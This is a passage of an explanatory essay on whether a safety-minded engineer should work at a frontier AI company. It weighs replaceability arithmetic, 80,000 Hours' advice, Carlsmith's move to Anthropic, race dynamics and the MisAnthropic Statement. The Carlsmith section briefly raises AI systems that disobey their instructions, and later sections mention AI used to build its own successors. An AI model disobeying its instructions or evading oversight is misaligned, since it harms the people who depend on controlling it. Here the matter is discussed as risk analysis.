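The table compares three jobs he might take: a safety job at a frontier AI company, a capabilities job at the same company, and a safety job at an outside organization. Every figure for good and harm is a guess.

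The replacement rates are slightly better supported. The highest is close to the German estimate for a single firm, the middle one is Todd's guess at the average, and the lowest is the bottom of his range. None of these figures comes from an AI company.

| Post | Owen's good − harm (guesses) | Replacement's good − harm (guesses) | Gain if r = 0.2 | Gain if r = 0.5 | Gain if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
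| Safety post at the company | 60 − 20 | 40 − 20 | 36 | 30 | 22 |
| Capabilities post at the company | 10 − 50 | 0 − 50 | −30 | −15 | 5 |
| Safety post outside | 30 − 0 | 20 − 0 | 26 | 20 | 12 |

With these guesses, the company safety post beats the outside one in every column. But Owen may be easier to replace at one employer than at the other. If the company has many good applicants and the government institute can't fill its post, the fair comparison is between 22 and 26, and he should work for the institute.

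Owen would do 40 units of net harm in the capabilities post, but his taking it makes the world slightly better when r is 0.9, because his replacement would do the same harm and none of the good. The strong version of the argument therefore applies once r passes 0.8. The result is fragile, because the gain disappears if Owen is good enough at the work to do 56 units of harm instead of 50.

The most important guess is how much harm comes with safety work. Suppose it is 70 units instead of 20, for both Owen and his replacement. The gains from the company safety post become −4, 5 and 17, so he should refuse the post if he is hard to replace and take it if he is easy to replace. This reverses the usual advice to go where you are hardest to replace, because the work now does more harm than good whoever does it, and Owen can only help by doing it with less net harm than his replacement would. He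 therefore needs to decide whether the company's safety work is good on balance before he considers how easily he could be replaced.

### What 80,000 Hours recommends

The overall verdict from 80,000 Hours is "it's complicated", as it was in 2023, when the article was called *Should you work at a leading AI lab*, but the warnings have grown stronger. The 2023 version said that some roles might be "very harmful for some people" and told readers to work out whether theirs was one of them. The current version says that some "might also be extremely harmful" and tells readers to be willing to leave. Between the two versions, OpenAI's staff forced the return of Sam Altman, several of the company's safety researchers resigned, and the public learned of its non-disparagement agreements.

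80,000 Hours' advice depends heavily on the role. It thinks most jobs at these companies, including those in sales, fundraising and communications, mainly speed up AI. It recommends avoiding them unless the applicant trusts the leadership enough to "feel awesome" about the company's success. By contrast, protecting models from theft is probably useful even at an irresponsible company. Among technical jobs, 80,000 Hours thinks training ever larger models speeds up AI the most, while adapting finished models for customers does so less directly.

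80,000 Hours also rejects the weak version of the replaceability argument. It repeats its older point that the person who gets an offer is probably better at the work than the runner-up, and adds that high salaries and fast hiring suggest companies are short of talent. The second point is weaker than it looks, because the replacement rate can't be inferred from pay. Its last reason, which doesn't depend on the labour market, is that there is "a strong common-sense moral case" against doing work you believe is harmful.

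The organisation's job board follows a similar rule. It lists jobs at frontier AI companies, but not those its staff consider harmful on balance, even if a reader might do less harm in them than somebody else would. They think such jobs would be too morally fraught to suggest to a stranger. They might list a job in which the average recruit would do harm but a reader would do good. Under this rule, the board would not list Owen's capabilities job at any replacement rate, even the one at which taking it would be better than declining it. The rule is sensible, since a stranger can't check the guesses involved. Critics have complained that the board still listed engineering and support jobs that mainly helped the companies grow.

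80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in the company. This connection doesn't make the advice wrong, and much of it is unflattering to the companies. Its age is probably a bigger problem, because its comparison of the companies dates from 2024.

### How much one person speeds things up

Nobody seems to have surveyed safety researchers properly on this question. The nearest thing is *Anonymous advice*, which 80,000 Hours collected before its 2023 review. The organisation asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI should take a role that advances capabilities, and 11 replied. Four were broadly against taking such a role, and most of the others accepted it under certain conditions. 80,000 Hours chose people it knew had a range of views, so the split is weak evidence of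 what the field believes.

One of the more favourable experts estimated the harm from the size of the field. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more person adds 1/6,000 to the field. The expert thought the benefits of having another safety-minded person in an influential position were likely to be much larger than this harm.

But a 1/6,000 share of a very large harm can still be large. To use two invented figures, suppose those 6,000 people together bring dangerous AI forward by ten years, and each extra year of preparation would raise humanity's chance of surviving by 2 percentage points. The average person's share is then about 15 hours, which lowers the chance of survival by about 0.003 of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to more than 250,000 deaths.

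People who favour joining use the same arithmetic. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a frontier AI company will manage to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that does what people want. If Owen could raise this to 20.01%, he would do a very large amount of good, about three times the harm done by the average researcher under the assumptions above. But if his work brought dangerous AI forward by two days instead of 15 hours, the harm would cancel out the good. Nobody can estimate either effect to within a few days or a hundredth of a percentage point, so the result mostly depends on a person's first guesses.

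The average may also mislead. Another of the experts thought that a few top researchers and engineers account for a large part of the progress, so a very talented person should be especially careful. This expert claimed that such a person doubles their impact by choosing safety over capabilities, because the choice both slows capabilities progress and speeds up safety research. That is true only if the person would otherwise have done capabilities work and nobody would have replaced them there.

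Some of the experts doubted that speeding up AI is always harmful. If researchers hold back while chip factories keep expanding, a later breakthrough could immediately run on a huge stock of chips, and the most dangerous period might pass faster. A race that ended sooner might also involve fewer companies. But one expert pointed out that some safety problems take a long time to solve, and that having better models to study can't make up for lost years.

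The expert who gave the most unusual answer thought the danger depended mainly on whether the first few companies to build transformative AI could deal with one another in good faith. On this view, a capabilities job at a large company is worthwhile for someone who can lower by 1% one company's estimate of the chance that another will betray it, but lowering it by 0.1% might not be enough. This is the assurance game again, with an employee as go-between. But hardly anyone could tell whether they had changed an executive's estimate by 1%, and the expert advised people who can't judge such things to stay out of capabilities research.

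### Advice to stay away

Some critics say engineers should never work at a frontier AI company, even on safety. They argue that none of the companies is on course to make superintelligence safe, and that any company that slowed down long enough to try would lose its investors. They think a few more safety researchers can't change that and mostly give the company an excuse to continue. The critics also doubt that an insider could usefully raise the alarm, because companies keep their most sensitive information among senior staff. And because a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, she may wait for clearer evidence until it is too late.

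A good reply is that only the company building a dangerous system can make it safe. If outsiders found a reliable method but nobody inside understood or wanted it, their work would be wasted. The critics answer that capabilities engineers could follow a published method. That may be true of a finished method, but today's methods need constant adjustment to each new model, and the people adjusting them need access to the model.

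The disagreement depends largely on what kind of problem AI safety is. If researchers can solve it by training models, watching how they go wrong and correcting the training, then a frontier AI company is a very good place to work on it. If solving it requires a theoretical advance that could take decades, the company is using up the time needed to make that advance. Both sides could therefore accept the same facts about hiring and still give Owen opposite advice.

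The critics also argue that a safety-minded engineer is better than whoever would otherwise take the job only if she won't be much better at capabilities work than the next candidate, her presence will make the company safer, and she couldn't do more good by working on policy. The first condition is uncomfortable for a talented engineer, because being much better at capabilities work would weaken her case for taking the job.

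### Joining a company that may cause a catastrophe

In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, to help Anthropic write the document that describes Claude's character. He thinks that technology like Anthropic's has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He joined anyway because he thought it might be the best way he could help.

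Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He doesn't treat this as decisive. He knows people doing safety work at institutions he thinks are much more likely to be harmful, and he believes they are right to be there. He gives the most weight to whether his own presence would help. That is close to premise 3, although he says the ethics can get complicated.

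He raises a serious objection to his own job. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't help with those. He replies that an obedient system could still cause a disaster by following badly written instructions, that the boundary between obeying and disobeying is often unclear, and that his background suits the work. Anthropic published Claude's constitution in 2026, and he was one of its main authors. The company would surely have produced a document like it without him, so his counterfactual impact is whatever he improved in it, plus anything his colleagues could do because he was there.

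Carlsmith concedes that Anthropic already employs a great many of the people who worry about AI safety. Concentrating them in one company may make them think alike and may discourage them from criticising it. He describes his decision to add to this concentration by joining as "biting the bullet". Under the terms he negotiated, Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he may write freely about AI in general as long as he speaks only for himself. Someone with less bargaining power might not get such terms.

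He planned to live so that he could leave, or lose the value of his shares, without hardship. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he was comfortable accepting shares at all, since his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. The challenge is fair, because a person who can afford a loss may still be reluctant to cause it. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so its staff can watch their price every day.

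Carlsmith doesn't think the benefits of advanced AI currently justify the risk of building superintelligence. In his view, the only viable justification is the replaceability argument that "someone else will develop it anyways", but he treats that premise as something people can change. If governments and companies restrained everybody at once, nobody could justify building it by saying that others would, and he supports such restraint. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

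### A careful company among less careful ones

The company-level argument is that careful developers should be at the frontier because other developers will be there anyway. Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. The founders didn't take anyone's place by starting a new company. OpenAI carried on, so there was one more frontier AI company.

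Suppose five companies are trying to build superintelligence, and each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe because it wrongly believes its system is safe. If their mistakes are independent and no company can stop the others, adding a careful company has these effects:

| Companies in the race | Chance of at least one catastrophic mistake |
|---|---|
| Five, with a 10% chance each | 41% |
| The same five, plus a careful one with a 5% chance | 44% |
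| Four, plus the careful one in place of the fifth | 38% |
| The original five at 9% each, plus the careful one | 41% |

A careful company increases the overall risk if it simply joins the race, but reduces it if it displaces a less careful company. Some displacement could happen because companies compete for the same chips, investors and staff. Without displacement, the careful company in this example has to reduce the others' chance of a mistake by about a tenth to make up for its own. It might also help by getting far enough ahead to use its AI to protect everyone else, but trying to get that far ahead speeds up the race.

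Anthropic mainly claims that it makes other AI companies more careful. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company has tried to create a "race to the top", in which safety is "something on which AI companies compete". In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, asked publicly why anyone should trust Anthropic. Amodei gave much the same answer as the spokesperson, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026). Some evidence supports the claim. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which set out the safety measures it would need as its models became more powerful. 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which published similar policies within about a year.

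If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its rivals would probably hire many of its staff and rent its chips, so much of its capabilities work would continue elsewhere, but some of its safety work might not. A person could therefore think that founding the company was a mistake and still want it to stay open. Only the second judgement bears on whether Owen should join, although the first may help him decide how far to trust its leaders.

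### What happened to the promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic changed its responsible scaling policy. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center for AI Safety's charge that the company dropped its unilateral pause commitments. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, called this the loss of a "veneer of safety" that Anthropic had used to market itself. She thought the policy had always focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots do today.

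The replaceability argument can justify Anthropic's decision to weaken its safety policy. If other companies will continue regardless, one that pauses alone gives up its lead and prevents little. But the same reasoning could justify dropping almost any safeguard that takes time. A company that justifies being at the frontier by being more careful than its rivals has to accept some disadvantages that they don't, or it loses that justification. If Anthropic's first policy led other companies to write their own, the weaker version may lead them to weaken theirs.

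The change also matters to people who joined believing that the company might stop. Three months earlier, Carlsmith had written that he wished he were more confident it would drop out of the race if necessary. A written promise would have given staff like him something to hold their employer to. A company can still pause without having promised to, but its employees will have to persuade it to do so when it has the most to lose.

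In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res 2026), Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you think you can do so more safely than your competitors. But he has no doubt that anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice. Whether a company meets this duty is a useful test of the company-level argument, because a company that sincerely regrets the race should be working hard to end it.

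Anthropic has done some of this. In September a spokesperson supported a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace its releases, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. But its conduct has been mixed. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a global slowdown in June, in the same fortnight that they released new flagship models and filed to go public. Anthropic also privately circulated a draft bill to regulate AI among legislators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He did not find it clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

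### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which it had organised with an unusually broad group of signers. The statement says that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI (AI systems used to build better AI systems) "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

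More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*), including Soares, David Krueger and Christopher Kutz. If the signers are right, Kutz's account of complicity would count against many of Anthropic's staff. Some people who want AI to develop as fast as possible also signed. Because some signers fear the technology and others mainly fear a single powerful company, the number of signatures is poor evidence for any one of the charges.

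Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in a statement quoted by Constantin that the signers agreed on little except how dangerous it is when a company believes everyone is better off with it in charge. This directly challenges the strong version of the replaceability argument. Every company can believe that its rivals would do worse, and the belief is most convenient for the company in the lead. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". They could be right even if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, because a careful company that reaches the most dangerous systems first may still face the greatest risk.

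Anthropic's spokesperson was responding to critics in general rather than to this statement. Besides mentioning the "race to the top", the spokesperson said that the company remained true to its vision of AI that puts "safety and humans at the center". This describes the company's aims but doesn't explain why it gave up the promise to pause.

Anthropic's conduct two weeks later was a better reply. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A company that sells its models gives up something by pausing releases, so the pause is more convincing than a statement of values. But it doesn't stop a company from training stronger models or using them to build their successors, which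 is what the signers fear most.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic can be the best available company and still not be good enough. He says people will admire it if they think AI safety is a hard problem that competent, well-meaning staff can solve with the company's current methods, but if the problem is much harder than that, the outlook is grim for every company. To help judge whether the company is good enough, and not just better than its competitors, Owen could ask the recruiter what test result would make it stop training a model, who would decide, and whether anyone on the safety team has ever stopped a training run.
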